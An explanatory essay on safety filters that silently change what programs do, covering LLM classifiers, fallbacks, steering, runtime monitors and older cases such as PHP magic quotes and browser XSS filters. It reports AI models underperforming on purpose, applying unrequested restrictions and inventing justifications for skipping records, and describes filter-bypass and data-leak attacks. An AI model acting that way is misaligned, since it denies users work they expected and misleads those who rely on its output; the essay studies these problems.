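# Safety Filters That Silently Change What a Program Does

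## How a safety filter can alter a program

A safety filter is software that inspects content entering or leaving a system and blocks, edits or redirects whatever matches its criteria for harm. Web and email systems had such filters long before large language models existed. These models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text or computer code in reply to a written request called a prompt. A filter is one kind of safeguard, which is any measure meant to prevent harm that acts on a model's input, its internal workings, its output or the code it writes. Training a model to decline certain requests is also a safeguard.

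When a safeguard triggers, the user may get a visible refusal, which plainly says that the system has not done some or all of the task. The system may instead do the work in altered form. The alteration is a silent change if it affects how the result behaves and nobody discloses this at the point of use to the person relying on it. (This definition needs a more exact test for "silent", since a line in a log file that nobody opens is disclosure of a sort.) Programs are especially vulnerable to silent changes because people mostly run them instead of reading them. A reader can usually tell that half an essay is missing, but a program with one extra condition still starts, accepts input and prints an answer.

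### What a program does and what it should do

Program semantics means a program's behaviour, the observable result it produces for each input, as distinct from the text that someone typed or a model generated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains one standard notation, ⟨P, s⟩ ⇓ s′, which means that program P, run from state s (roughly, the values in memory at the start), ends in state s′. Renaming a program's variables throughout changes much of its text without affecting any results, whereas replacing a single "less than" with "less than or equal to" adds only one character but may change the result for exactly one input.

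Judging whether a program's behaviour is right takes a specification as well as a semantics. The specification is the statement, written or implied, of what the program should do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, customers want a phone app to stop nuisance calls. The specification turns this intention into requirements that the app keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every set number of days, and check each incoming call against it. The philosopher Raymond Turner writes that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing built from it, so when the two differ, the program is wrong. Turner grants that this is an idealisation. Developers do revise specifications, sometimes because they find that the document misstated what the users wanted.

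An ordinary coding request leaves most of the specification unstated. Someone who asks for a function that adds up a patient's doses doesn't bother to say that it should count all of them. A safeguard that makes the function skip some doses still violates the specification, even though the request never explicitly rules this out.

### From prompt to running program

Suppose a developer at a hospital asks a coding assistant for that function. Before the model starts on the request, a classifier may score it. A classifier is a smaller model, or sometimes a set of rules, that sorts text into categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5 describes classifiers that trigger on topics such as cybersecurity and biology. Topic is a rough guide to purpose. Pan, in *Your Provider's Safety Filter Is Product Policy You Can't Edit*, gives the example of a question about the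 lethal dose of a medicine. The question may be a sign of intended self-harm if a member of the public asks it, but it is routine from a doctor, and a filter that processes only the words cannot tell the two apart. Word lists are an even rougher guide. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* describes a list on which an administrator sets each keyword to "block", which rejects the request, or "mask", which replaces the word with three asterisks.

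Some filters edit the prompt more heavily than masking does. In NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, an input check can rephrase the prompt, so the model answers a slightly different question from the one the developer asked. The toolkit can also discard individual passages from documents that the application looks up to help the model. If a discarded passage explained the hospital's record format, the model has to guess the format.

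Training takes effect months before the developer types anything, and it leaves no event to log. For some tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of its model, with the harmlessness safeguards removed, to measure what the model can do without them. The separation is imperfect, since Anthropic observed that even this version had some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of biology tasks with possible harmful uses.

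Safeguards can also alter a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each step of generating an answer. *Self-Guard* (2026) recounts findings that a concept or behaviour can correspond to a single direction in the space of activations. Activation steering shifts the activations along that direction. In its simplest form, it replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the size of the shift. Researchers have used it to change behaviours including refusal, writing style and the strength of the model's reasoning. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a conditional version, in which α is effectively zero until a classifier on the activations detects something undesired. A developer whose request triggered the steering would see an ordinary-looking function, perhaps written with weaker reasoning.

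A flagged request may also go to a fallback, which is another, usually weaker, model. In Claude's own apps, Anthropic automatically sends requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag to one of its Opus models and notifies the user. It blocks flagged requests made through the API, the interface other programs use to call the model, unless the developer has set up a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if the switch happens while text is streaming to the user, the replacement model continues from the partial output, with a marker where it takes over. Two models can therefore write different parts of the same function. In some cybersecurity and biology cases, OpenAI lets the user choose between waiting for extra safety checks and retrying on a faster model that may be less capable.

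An output filter acts on an answer after the model has generated it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists blocking, which replaces the content with a stock message, and masking. The software company Guardrails AI offers more options, and its *OnFail Actions* shows how each one handles the reply "damn you!". The "fix" setting returns "you!" to the caller. The damage is obvious in a sentence. A filter that deletes an offending word from source code may leave a program that won't run, which is also obvious. But if the filter removes the whole line, the program may still run and the change may go unnoticed.

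Many coding assistants now work as agents that edit files, run commands and carry out long series of steps. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a move from models that could complete a few lines in an editor to models that work on their own for hours or even days. At any step, the model may be over-cautious, applying restrictions that nobody asked for and no rule requires. For example, it might add a condition that skips any record with an alarming label. External safeguards can also act on the agent's steps. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to deny unauthorised actions, pause ambiguous ones for human approval, and "fail closed", so that nothing goes ahead when review is unavailable.

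The last changes may come long after the request, when a security engineer or an automated tool reviews the finished code and makes it stricter, perhaps by rejecting labels that contain unusual characters. Either may work without the original request, and so may lack information about which labels the hospital uses.

These safeguards overlap by design. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends combining monitors on a model's internal signals with separate input and output filters, because attackers can often get past text filters by disguising what they write. When safeguards are layered this way, an odd piece of code has several possible causes.

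### Five possible responses

A safeguard can allow the work through unchanged, refuse it, or fall back to another model. It can also edit the work by masking, deleting, replacing or adding something, or it can deliberately lower the quality of the answer. Few points in the chain offer all five options. Lowering the quality on purpose without telling the user is hidden weakening. Anthropic's first safeguard on requests to Fable 5 about building frontier AI models was meant to work this way, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, but the company replaced it with a fallback within days.

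| Where the safeguard acts | Responses | What might happen to the dose function |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the input | Allow, refuse, fall back | The developer gets no function, or another model's |
| Edits to the prompt | Edit, weaken | The model writes code for a reworded request |
| Training | Allow, refuse, weaken | The model declines part of the task or does it less well |
| Internal activations | Allow, refuse, weaken | Less reasoning goes into the code, and a rare case slips through |
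| Choice of model | Fall back | A weaker model writes some or all of it |
| Filter on the output | Allow, refuse, edit | A line disappears |
| The agent's own caution | Refuse, edit | An extra condition skips some records |
| Later security edits | Edit | A new check rejects labels that used to pass |

A single setting can determine how a system responds when output fails a check. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists seven possible actions. One raises an exception, which interrupts the program's normal work and reports that something went wrong. Another removes the failing field and returns the rest, and a third returns nothing. The company recommends exceptions as applications grow more complex, because the surrounding code can then respond differently to different failures.

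### Three dose records

Here is the hospital's function, in the language Python, as it should be:

```python
def total_dose(records):
    return sum(record["mg"] for record in records)
```

In an invented example, a patient has three records for the day, of 200, 150 and 400 milligrams, and a nurse has labelled the third "evening, overdose watch". The correct total is 750. A safety filter with "overdose" on its word list sits between the hospital's database and the function. The vocabulary is realistic because, as Pan points out, software for doctors has to refer to overdose thresholds by name.

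If the filter refuses, it raises an exception, so the function never runs and the caller gets an error instead of a number. If the filter instead drops the offending record, the function receives a list of two records and returns 350. The function's text is unchanged, but the program the hospital runs includes the filter and therefore has different semantics.

The outcome depends on what the filter removes. If it masks only the flagged word, the label becomes "evening, *** watch", the 400 is unchanged, and the total is still 750. If it blanks the amount, the program stops with an error close to the cause, because Python can't add a number to an empty value. If it drops the whole record, the program returns a wrong total without an error, because the function can add two records as easily as three.

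Dependability engineering is the study of how systems fail and how to keep them working. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper in the field by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, classifies the threats to a system as faults, errors and failures. In the hospital's case, the fault is the filter's rule, the error is the shortened list in memory, and the failure is the 350 that the function returns. Slides from LAAS, the French laboratory where Laprie worked, divide failures into signaled and unsignaled ones. The exception is a signaled failure, and the 350 is an unsignaled one.

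An unsignaled failure can spread because the next component's checks don't catch it. The figure 350 is a positive whole number and an ordinary daily amount, so it passes checks on type and range. If the next program must decide whether the patient may have another 200 mg, under a daily ceiling of 900 mg invented for this example, the correct total would bring the sum to 950 mg and the program would withhold the dose, but the filtered total brings it to 550 mg, so the program approves the dose. If the program had received an exception instead of a total, it would have had nothing to add, and someone would have had to investigate.

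The error also becomes harder to notice in later calculations. If the patient's true total is 750 mg on each of seven days, and the filter drops a 400 mg record on one of them, that day's total becomes 350 mg and the weekly average falls to about 693 mg. The average is only 57 mg too low, which looks like normal variation. The error is caught only if a person or program independently knows the right figure, such as a nurse with a paper chart. Guardrails AI logs every failed check, whatever action follows, so a record of the deletion may well exist, but it isn't attached to the 350 mg total.

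Refusals can also go unnoticed if the calling code handles them badly. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a request, the reply arrives with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and a separate field marks it as a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss the refusal, and that a refused request in a batch comes back as "succeeded". A refusal can also interrupt an answer partway, so Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output. Suppose the hospital had a model read the amounts out of the records, and the classifier stopped it at the third label. Code that ignored the refusal field would add only the first two amounts, 200 and 150, and get 350.

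## When a change is silent, and when it changes behaviour

The 350 mg total that came from ignoring a refusal field is hard to classify. Anthropic's system reported the refusal, but only to the hospital's code. The nurse who acts on the number doesn't see that report, so it makes sense to call the change silent.

A definition that gives this verdict has three conditions. A program has undergone a silent change when:

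1. a safeguard caused the change,
2. the program's observable behaviour now differs from its specification for at least one input, and
3. nobody told the person relying on the result at the point of use.

### What counts as the cause

Roughly, a safeguard caused the change if the departure from the specification goes away when the safeguard does and everything else stays the same. Take "overdose" off the word list, run the function on the same three records, and it returns 750. This test breaks down when safeguards overlap. Suppose one filter drops records containing "overdose" and another drops records containing "watch". Removing either filter on its own still leaves a total of 350, so by the simple test neither caused anything, which is absurd. The test has to remove them together. (Outsiders can rarely switch off a hosted model's safeguards at all, so in practice they have to infer the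 cause from other evidence.)

Identical outputs can have different causes. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven reasons a reply from Claude can end, including that it reached the length limit the developer set and that Claude declined to respond. A half-written function may look the same in either case, but only the refusal comes from a safeguard.

The damage doesn't have to be intentional. Whoever put "overdose" on the list presumably wanted to protect people. But the measure must exist to prevent harm, and it can be unclear whether it does. In its developer documentation, Anthropic says one classifier catches requests that could help build competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic justifies its safeguard in this area mainly by the risk of speeding up developers whose own protections may be weaker. If the commercial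 reason were the only real one, this would be a product restriction, outside the definition. Since Anthropic gives both reasons, it seems fair to count it as a safeguard.

### What counts as a change in behaviour

Suppose the dose function contains a comment, a note for human readers that starts with a hash sign:

```python
def total_dose(records):
    # Count every record, including overdose watch.
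    return sum(record["mg"] for record in records)
```

A filter that masks "overdose" leaves the comment reading "including *** watch". Python ignores this comment, so the function still returns the same total for every list of records. This isn't a silent change, because the filter changed the text but not the semantics.

Masking a comment can sometimes change what a program does. Python reads a file's character encoding from a comment in the first two lines, if one declares it, so masking that line could make the program misread its own text or fail to start. A coding agent that edits the file next month may also rely on comments that Python ignores. Without the masked word, the agent has less reason to keep counting such records, so the masking could contribute to a change in behaviour much later.

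Vague requests are harder to judge. Let S(x) be the set of results that the specification accepts for input x. For the dose function and the three records, S(x) contains only 750, so 350 is outside it. Suppose instead that the developer had asked only for a script to "tidy up" the day's records, and a safeguard made the script drop the one labelled "overdose watch". The request doesn't specify whether a tidy list has two records or three, so S(x) may contain both lists.

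Comparing the result with what the system would have produced without the safeguard can show that the safeguard changed something, but not that the result is wrong. A developer's later complaint doesn't settle that either. A developer who says that every record obviously had to stay may be right, or may be reinterpreting the request in hindsight. Without evidence from before the complaint, such as earlier scripts or a written procedure, the behaviour condition is undetermined.

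Weakened answers raise a similar problem. A safeguard might lead a model to write a program that gives correct results but runs ten times slower than it could. This changes the program's behaviour only if speed was part of the specification. A written time limit would settle that, but without one it depends on whether a request implies a requirement of best effort. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a passage generated by Fable 5 that describes such an "implicit contract". A model's output is weak evidence of what its maker owes to customers, especially as the post's author thinks that articles the model found online probably influenced it. Still, people usually choose a stronger model because they expect better work, and a specification can be implied by what both sides know. On that view, deliberately slow code violates the specification.

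### Where a notice can appear

The point of use is the moment when someone acts on a result. A notice counts as disclosure at that point only if it reaches that person before they act and concerns that particular result. A notice might appear in any of five places, ordered here roughly from best to worst at meeting these conditions.

The most direct way to disclose a change is to put a notice in the answer. "350 mg from two records; a content filter removed a third record" gives the nurse a reason to stop. Generated code complicates this, because the model's answer goes to the developer and the program's result goes to someone else. If the model adds a comment that the function skips certain records, a developer who reads it knows about the change, but the nurse sees only the total.

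Response metadata is information attached to a reply for the calling program to read, so the user learns what it discloses only if the developer passes it on. Even detailed metadata can be easy to miss. Anthropic marks the point where a fallback model takes over, but for about an hour afterwards it may send requests in the same conversation straight to that model. Those replies carry no marker, because no model declined the requests, so the developer has to check the model's name and the usage record. For refusals that interrupt a streamed answer, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warns that the reply includes no refusal message and tells developers to supply one for the user.

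HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to communicate, once had a similar notice, a header called Warning. http.dev's *Warning* explains that the intermediate machines that store and relay web pages could use it to flag a stale response or a transformation they had applied. That is close to what a filter would need. The current caching standard, *HTTP Caching* (2022), dropped the header. Requestly's *Warning*, a reference page from a software company, attributes the removal to software not widely generating the header or showing it to users.

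A log entry can help an engineer find out later why Tuesday's total was low, but it doesn't help the nurse on Tuesday. If nobody reads the log before someone acts on the result, the change is silent, and the entry only makes it easier to investigate. The ordering isn't strict, though, because a log that triggers an alarm on the ward is more useful than metadata that every program discards.

People can learn from general documentation that a safeguard exists, but not when it has acted. Anthropic originally disclosed its hidden limits on Fable 5 in Section 1.5 of a system card of more than 300 pages. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the launch post left them out. A researcher who read that section could learn that some answers would be weaker, but not which ones. Knowing this helps people decide whether to use the model at all, but it doesn't count as disclosure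 at the point of use for any single answer, and it wouldn't have even if it had been on the front page.

The last possibility is that no notice exists anywhere. Outsiders then have only the program's behaviour to go on.

### Wrong results with other origins

Many wrong totals have nothing to do with safeguards. A developer might write `records[:-1]` in the dose function, which in Python means every record except the last. The function then returns 350 for the same patient, as it did when the filter dropped the record. This is an ordinary bug, and removing all the hospital's safeguards would not fix it.

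Language models also invent facts. A model might write a function that leaves "watch" entries out of the total, so that the result is again 350, and add a comment saying that hospitals do this by convention, when no such convention exists. This could be a plain error or the effect of a safeguard, and the code alone isn't enough to tell which. Safety training may have made the model so cautious about overdoses that it would have left the entries out anyway, and the invented convention only serves as a justification.

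A model may also make an unrequested edit because it seems helpful. If it converts the total to grams, the function returns 0.75. That departs from the specification and is dangerous if the next program expects milligrams. But no safeguard caused the change, because the conversion wasn't meant to prevent harm.

An openly partial answer includes a notice that a safeguard withheld something. It meets every condition for a silent change except the disclosure condition, and it can easily come to meet that one too. If another program extracts the number from "350 mg from two records; a content filter removed a third" and discards the rest, the change becomes silent for everyone who relies on that program.

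### Monitors that can only halt

The mathematical theory of software that interferes with other software long predates filters for language models. In runtime enforcement, a monitor follows the actions of a running program, the target, and intervenes to make sure they satisfy a policy. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors whose only response is to terminate the target when it is about to violate the policy. Firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems belong to this class.

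Schneider represents a run of the target as a sequence σ of actions. For the policies that such monitors can enforce, there is a test P̂ that applies to each run separately, so P̂(σ) is true if the run σ obeys the policy. The monitor has information only about the steps so far and the one about to happen, and two restrictions follow from this. If a partial run τ breaks the policy, no continuation can repair it:

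¬P̂(τ) ⇒ for every σ, ¬P̂(τσ)

Here τσ means τ followed by σ. Also, any run that breaks the policy must do so after some finite number of steps i:

¬P̂(σ) ⇒ for some i, ¬P̂(σ[..i])

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. Policies that meet these restrictions are safety properties, which means that they rule out some definite bad event. "Every customer who pays eventually gets served" isn't a safety property. However long the customer has waited, service might still come, so there is never a step at which the monitor could establish a violation. Schneider's monitor can prevent a seller from doing anything except serving the customer after payment, but it can't prevent the seller from simply stopping.

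One of Schneider's examples is a policy against sending messages after reading a file, which might stop a program from leaking the file's contents. The monitor for this policy has two states. In the first, it allows every action, and a FileRead action moves it to the second. There it allows every action except Send, and it terminates the program if the program attempts a Send.

A monitor that terminated every program immediately would also satisfy this policy. Schneider recognises that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the weaker one too, but may forbid harmless runs, and at the extreme forbids them all. The theory therefore needs a second standard to protect runs that already complied.

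### Monitors that can also edit

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit automata*, compared several kinds of monitor and the policies that each can enforce. The most powerful is the edit automaton, which can suppress an action, insert one, or let it pass. According to the history in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), they introduced two requirements, soundness and transparency, for judging whether such monitors work correctly. Write E(σ) for the actions that actually take place when the target attempts σ. Then:

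- Soundness: for every σ, P̂(E(σ)).
- Transparency: for every σ, if P̂(σ), then E(σ) ≈ σ.

The sign ≈ stands for an agreed definition of equivalence. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) states the strictest version, in which the monitor may not alter a valid run in any way. A sound monitor produces only output that obeys the policy, and a transparent monitor leaves intact whatever already obeyed it. A monitor that terminates everything is sound but not transparent, while one that never intervenes is transparent but not sound.

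Editing lets a monitor enforce some policies that it can't enforce by halting the program. When the customer tries to pay, for example, the monitor can suppress the payment and insert it only after the seller provides the service, so the customer never pays for a service that doesn't arrive.

Suppose the hospital runs a nightly job under Schneider's policy, which forbids any Send after a FileRead. The job announces that it has started, reads the dose records, sends the total to the ward, and writes a line to its log.

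| The job attempts | Halting monitor | Monitor that suppresses | Monitor that suppresses and inserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send "job started" | Send "job started" | Send "job started" | Send "job started" |
| FileRead records | FileRead records | FileRead records | FileRead records |
| Send "total 750 mg" | Job terminated | Nothing happens | Save "total withheld" |
| Save "total sent" | | Save "total sent" | Save "total sent" |

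None of the three resulting runs contains a Send after the FileRead, so all three outcomes are sound. Each monitor would also leave alone a job that read the records and then only saved its results, as transparency requires. In these three runs, though, the ward never gets the total. When the monitor halts the job, the missing log line is at least a clue. When it only suppresses the message, the job carries on and logs that it sent a total that never went out (unless the monitor returns an error that the job is written to handle). The monitor with both powers leaves two log entries that contradict each other. It can't send the ward an explanation, because that would also be a Send after a FileRead.

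### What transparency does not require

Transparency in this theory means leaving permitted runs intact. It doesn't require the monitor to tell anyone when it changes a run, and it doesn't limit how large the change may be. A monitor that responded to the forbidden Send by deleting all the dose records would be sound, because deletion isn't sending, and transparent, because it would still leave valid runs alone. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* credits Bielova and colleagues with observing that soundness and transparency don't specify how far a monitor should modify an invalid run.

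Schneider considered notifying the target program when it attempts a forbidden step, so that it could try another, but argued that making this compulsory would shrink the set of enforceable policies "with no apparent gain". The notice would go to the program rather than its users, and the gain concerns which policies a monitor can enforce, so this isn't an argument for keeping users uninformed. The same focus on enforceability lets Schneider treat replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one as "not materially different" from halting. The choice between them has little effect on whether the policy holds, but it matters a great deal to ward staff who are waiting for a total.

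The theory judges a monitor against a policy, whereas a silent change is a departure from the target's specification. Take the filter that drops the nurse's 400 mg record. If its policy is that no record containing "overdose" may pass, the filter is sound and transparent. If the policy is that no harmful content may pass, the same code isn't transparent, because it has altered a valid run, and the dropped record is a false positive. Schneider warns of a related gap between a rule and its formal version. A ban on Send works only if it covers every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

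Researchers now apply these ideas to language-model agents. AGENT-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), checks an agent's tool calls (its requests to run other software) against rules about their order, such as a rule that authentication must come before some other call. It checks each call while the model is still generating it, so it may detect a violation before anything has run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes other enforcers that check a rule in milliseconds and then block, log or redirect the action. It also concludes that blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task safely, which is the same problem as in the ward example.

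Enforcement can also improve the result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines small Python checks on an agent's tool calls and on the state of the database it works with. On the paper's benchmark, these checks could raise agents' task completion rate because they blocked actions that would have corrupted the database without producing an error and made the task impossible to recover. Such a safeguard changes what the agent does, and may do so without notice to the customer. When it brings the outcome into line with the specification, it doesn't meet the behaviour condition, so it isn't a silent change as defined above.

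## Filters that rewrote programs before language models

Programmers already had years of experience with safeguards that edit text when someone first attached one to a language model. Much of that experience came from the web, where a page or form mixes data with code, and changing one character can cause data to be treated as code, or code as data.

### Magic quotes

PHP, a language for writing websites, had a feature called magic quotes that was meant to stop SQL injection. In SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a form, and a careless program passes it on to the database. Magic quotes edited all input from the browser instead of rejecting suspicious input. The PHP Manual's *What are Magic Quotes* explains that the feature was on by default and put a backslash before each single quote, double quote, backslash and null character.

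The backslash tells the database to treat the next character as ordinary text. Here is a query for a patient named O'Brien, without magic quotes and then with them:

```
SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = 'O\'Brien'
```

In the upper line, the database reads the name as "O" and tries to parse the rest as a command. In the lower line, it finds O'Brien.

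PHP added the backslash before the program had decided what to do with the name, so if the program put it in an email, the patient's name became O\'Brien. The PHP Manual mentions emails full of stray backslashes. The problem was worse in forms that redisplayed what the visitor had typed, because each submission added more backslashes. If a quote already has k backslashes in front of it, the next submission doubles those and adds one for the quote, giving 2k + 1. A quote that starts with none therefore has 1 after the first submission, 3 after the second and 7 after the third. A user who reported this duplication to PHP and asked for placeholders in queries, which would keep the data apart from the command, was told in February 2000 that people who disliked the feature didn't have to use it.

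Magic quotes were also a weak defence. If a query compares a patient's number without quotation marks around it, the input `1 OR 1=1` selects every patient, and magic quotes do not change that input because it contains none of the four characters they escape. In *Magic Quotes*, Shiflett judged the escaping too incomplete to count as a security safeguard for any purpose.

A server setting determined whether a program received the backslashes, so the same code could behave differently on two machines. According to the manual, PHP's sample settings turned the feature on for development and off for production. A developer who used both would have tested a program on input with the added backslashes, then released it to run on input without them.

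PHP deprecated magic quotes in version 5.3.0 and removed them in 5.4.0. PHP Manual's *Magic Quotes* recommends that programs escape data when they use it, if needed. Removal was awkward because, as PHP's *Request for Comments* on the change noted, some people used the feature, others had merely left it on, and others had written code to check for it. WordPress, the publishing system, went on adding the slashes itself. Its developers aimed to stop this eventually, and drafted a switch that would let plugin authors test their code without the slashes.

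### Internet Explorer rewrites the page

The backslashes also complicated a later filter in Google's Chrome browser, which compared what the browser sent to a site with what came back. The filter had to ignore backslashes because a PHP server might have added some.

That filter was meant to block cross-site scripting, or XSS. Suppose a site's search page repeats the search term, as in "No results for asthma". In an attack called reflected XSS, an attacker sends someone a link in which the search term is a script, a small program for the browser to run. When the person opens the link, the server copies the script into the page, and the browser runs it with the site's privileges. Sites ought to fix this flaw themselves, but many never did, so browser makers tried to protect visitors in the browser.

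Microsoft's *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation* (2008) describes the method in Internet Explorer 8. The filter scanned the outgoing request for patterns typical of an attack. If it found one, it built a search pattern from the match, looked for the same text in the page that came back, and replaced a chosen character with a hash sign:

```
In the request:     <SCRIPT src="evil.js">
In the reply:       <SCRIPT src="evil.js">
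After filtering:    <SC#IPT src="evil.js">
```

Browsers don't recognise a "SC#IPT" tag, so the script never runs. Microsoft ruled out blocking whole pages because it wanted to avoid breaking websites. The browser showed visitors a notice, which Microsoft's *Using IE8 to mitigate XSS attack* reproduces: "Internet Explorer has modified this page to prevent a potential cross-site-scripting attack." Visitors could hardly judge what the missing script had been for, and the site's developers, who could have, didn't see the notice.

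The filter could not determine whether text in the reply had come from the request. *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (Bates, Barth and Jackson, 2010) showed how to exploit this. If a page always loads a security library with the tag `<script src="secure.js">`, an attacker can add the same tag to the end of a link to the page. The page ignores the added text, but the filter finds the tag in both the request and the reply, treats it as a reflected attack, and disables the library. The rest of the page then runs without the library's protection. In the same way, an attacker could make the filter damage the style sheet that confined third-party gadgets on Facebook to their own areas of the page, and then draw a fake login form on a genuine Facebook page.

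Rewriting could even create an XSS hole where none had existed. Microsoft's 2008 post had warned that the choice of which character to overwrite was delicate, and gave the quotation mark as an example of a bad choice. Here is an invented image tag in which an attacker controls only the description, followed by the same tag after a filter has replaced the quotation mark that opens it:

```html
<img src="beach.png" alt="sunset onload=alert(1) ">
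<img src="beach.png" alt=#sunset onload=alert(1) ">
```

The original tag contains "onload=alert(1)" as part of a harmless description, but the altered tag ends the description at the first space, which turns that text into an instruction to run code when the image loads.

The filter avoided replacing quotation marks for this reason, but it still had a similar bug. Microsoft's *Creating XSS* calls it "not quite as obvious, but along the same lines", and credits the researchers David Lindsay and Eduardo Vela Nava with finding it. They presented their attacks in Barcelona in 2010. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers reveal Internet Explorer 8 XSS filtering flaw* lists Google, Wikipedia, Twitter and Microsoft's Bing among the sites they could compromise. After Microsoft issued a fix, the US vulnerability database (NVD) recorded another flaw, *CVE-2010-1489*, which again exposed sites with no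 XSS weakness of their own. The designers had foreseen this kind of danger and still missed a case of it, which suggests that choosing carefully which characters to replace wasn't enough.

### Chrome tries disabling, then blocking, then disabling again

Bates and colleagues ran the Chrome filter, XSS Auditor, later, after the browser had worked out which parts of the page were script. It could then block a suspect script without changing the page's text, so it couldn't turn a description into code. Of 145 live XSS weaknesses sampled from a public list, they classed 96.5% as the kind their design should block. An attacker could still switch off a chosen script by copying it into a link. For site owners worried about this, they offered a setting that blanked the whole page instead.

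In 2016 a Chrome engineer proposed blocking the whole page by default instead of filtering out individual scripts. West (2016), in *Intent to Ship*, called filtering "in some ways the worst of all possible worlds", because a page had no defense against losing one script. Over a week on Chrome's developer version, the browser had filtered scripts 2,617 times and blocked 16 pages, so the proposal would completely break thousands of pages that filtering had only partly broken. West thought this was partly an advantage, since developers would notice the breakage and fix it. The absolute risk was small, roughly 0.0003% of page views by one measure. In one participant's scan of the top million sites, about 93% of those that set the filter's header had already asked for blocking. Chrome made blocking the default in version 57.

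Blocking had a weakness of its own, which MBSD's *Information theft attacks abusing browser's XSS filter* (2016) had set out that April. Suppose a page contains the script `var secret='1234'`. An attacker's site loads the page in several hidden frames, each with a different guess in its link:

| Guess in the link | Filter's response | What the attacker can detect |
|---|---|---|
| `var secret='1232'` | None | The page loads |
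| `var secret='1233'` | None | The page loads |
| `var secret='1234'` | Blocks the page | The page is missing |

An attacker could learn the secret by detecting that the page had been blocked. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's pages, but a site could detect a block indirectly in several ways, such as by counting the frames inside the page. The attack needed a short secret and some other uncommon conditions. Rewriting the page leaked less than blocking it, because it changed less. MBSD concluded that none of the three settings was right for everyone, because turning the filter off left a site's own bugs exposed, rewriting could create new ones, and blocking could leak data.

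Chrome 74 switched from blocking pages back to filtering them in 2019, after researchers found new ways to detect blocked pages. The Daily Swig's *Researcher demonstrates how filter-by-default can introduce further problems for user security* describes how a researcher known as terjanq, working on a security challenge, then made Chrome disable a file that calculated hashes (short fingerprints of data). The site's validator depended on that file, so it failed, and terjanq's script ran. Braun had argued that year for removing the filter.

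Google did so within months. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave the reasons, including "Once detected, there's nothing good to do." Microsoft had already dropped its filter from the Edge browser in 2018. text/plain's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018) recounts that a bug had made the filter check the wrong page loads, and that the engineers who investigated the resulting complaints decided the filter wasn't worth keeping. Apple's Fulgham (2021), in *Intent to Remove*, announced that WebKit, the engine behind Safari, would also remove its filter.

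Security Boulevard's *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities* (2019) quotes a statement by Vela Nava, by then at Google, that the company had found no evidence that the filter stopped any XSS. Google had also found ways around the filter for every internal bug that triggered it over three months. Vela Nava added that developers were harder to persuade to fix bugs when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack. MBSD, however, thought the filters had prevented some real exploitation. Google's survey covered its own bugs, so it doesn't show how much the filters helped neglected sites elsewhere.

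The recommended replacement, Content Security Policy, lets a site's developers declare which scripts its pages may run. The browser enforces those rules instead of guessing from matching text.

### The Debian edit

Magic quotes and the browser filters were automatic, but in 2006 a person made a comparable change by hand to Debian Linux's version of OpenSSL, a library that programs use for encryption. OpenSSL's secret keys are only as hard to guess as the random numbers used to generate them.

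Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, had warned that OpenSSL was reading memory that had never been set to a known value, which is a bug in most programs. Two nearly identical lines caused the warnings. One mixed the leftover contents of a memory buffer into the random number generator as an optional extra, while the other mixed in all the generator's input, including the real randomness. Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the package, asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing both lines, and a developer there supported the idea if it helped with debugging. Roeckx removed them, and the warnings stopped.

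The only input that still varied was the process number, which Linux assigns to each running program and which had a default maximum of 32,768. If two people with the same type of machine each ran the key-making program as process 4711 and asked for the same kind of key, they would get the same secret key. An attacker could generate all the possible keys for each type of machine and key in advance and try them all.

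Each weak key had the right length and format, and it encrypted and decrypted correctly, so inspecting a single key did not reveal the problem. Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, found the flaw, and Debian disclosed it in May 2008, more than a year and a half after the change. The fix restored the essential line, but updating the library did not repair existing keys. Debian published lists of weak keys, and users had to replace theirs. For *When Private Keys are Public* (2009), Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with vulnerable certificates. The scans began four days after disclosure, and 30% of the servers vulnerable then were still vulnerable almost six months later.

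The edit was meant to quiet a warning, not to prevent harm, so it isn't strictly a case of a safeguard silently changing a program. It belongs here because the checking tool correctly reported what the code did but had no information about why. A reviewer who aims only to clear warnings can remove code that the program needs.

### The case for carrying on

Despite these reasons for stopping a program, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004) argued in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* for letting it continue, and supported their argument with experiments.

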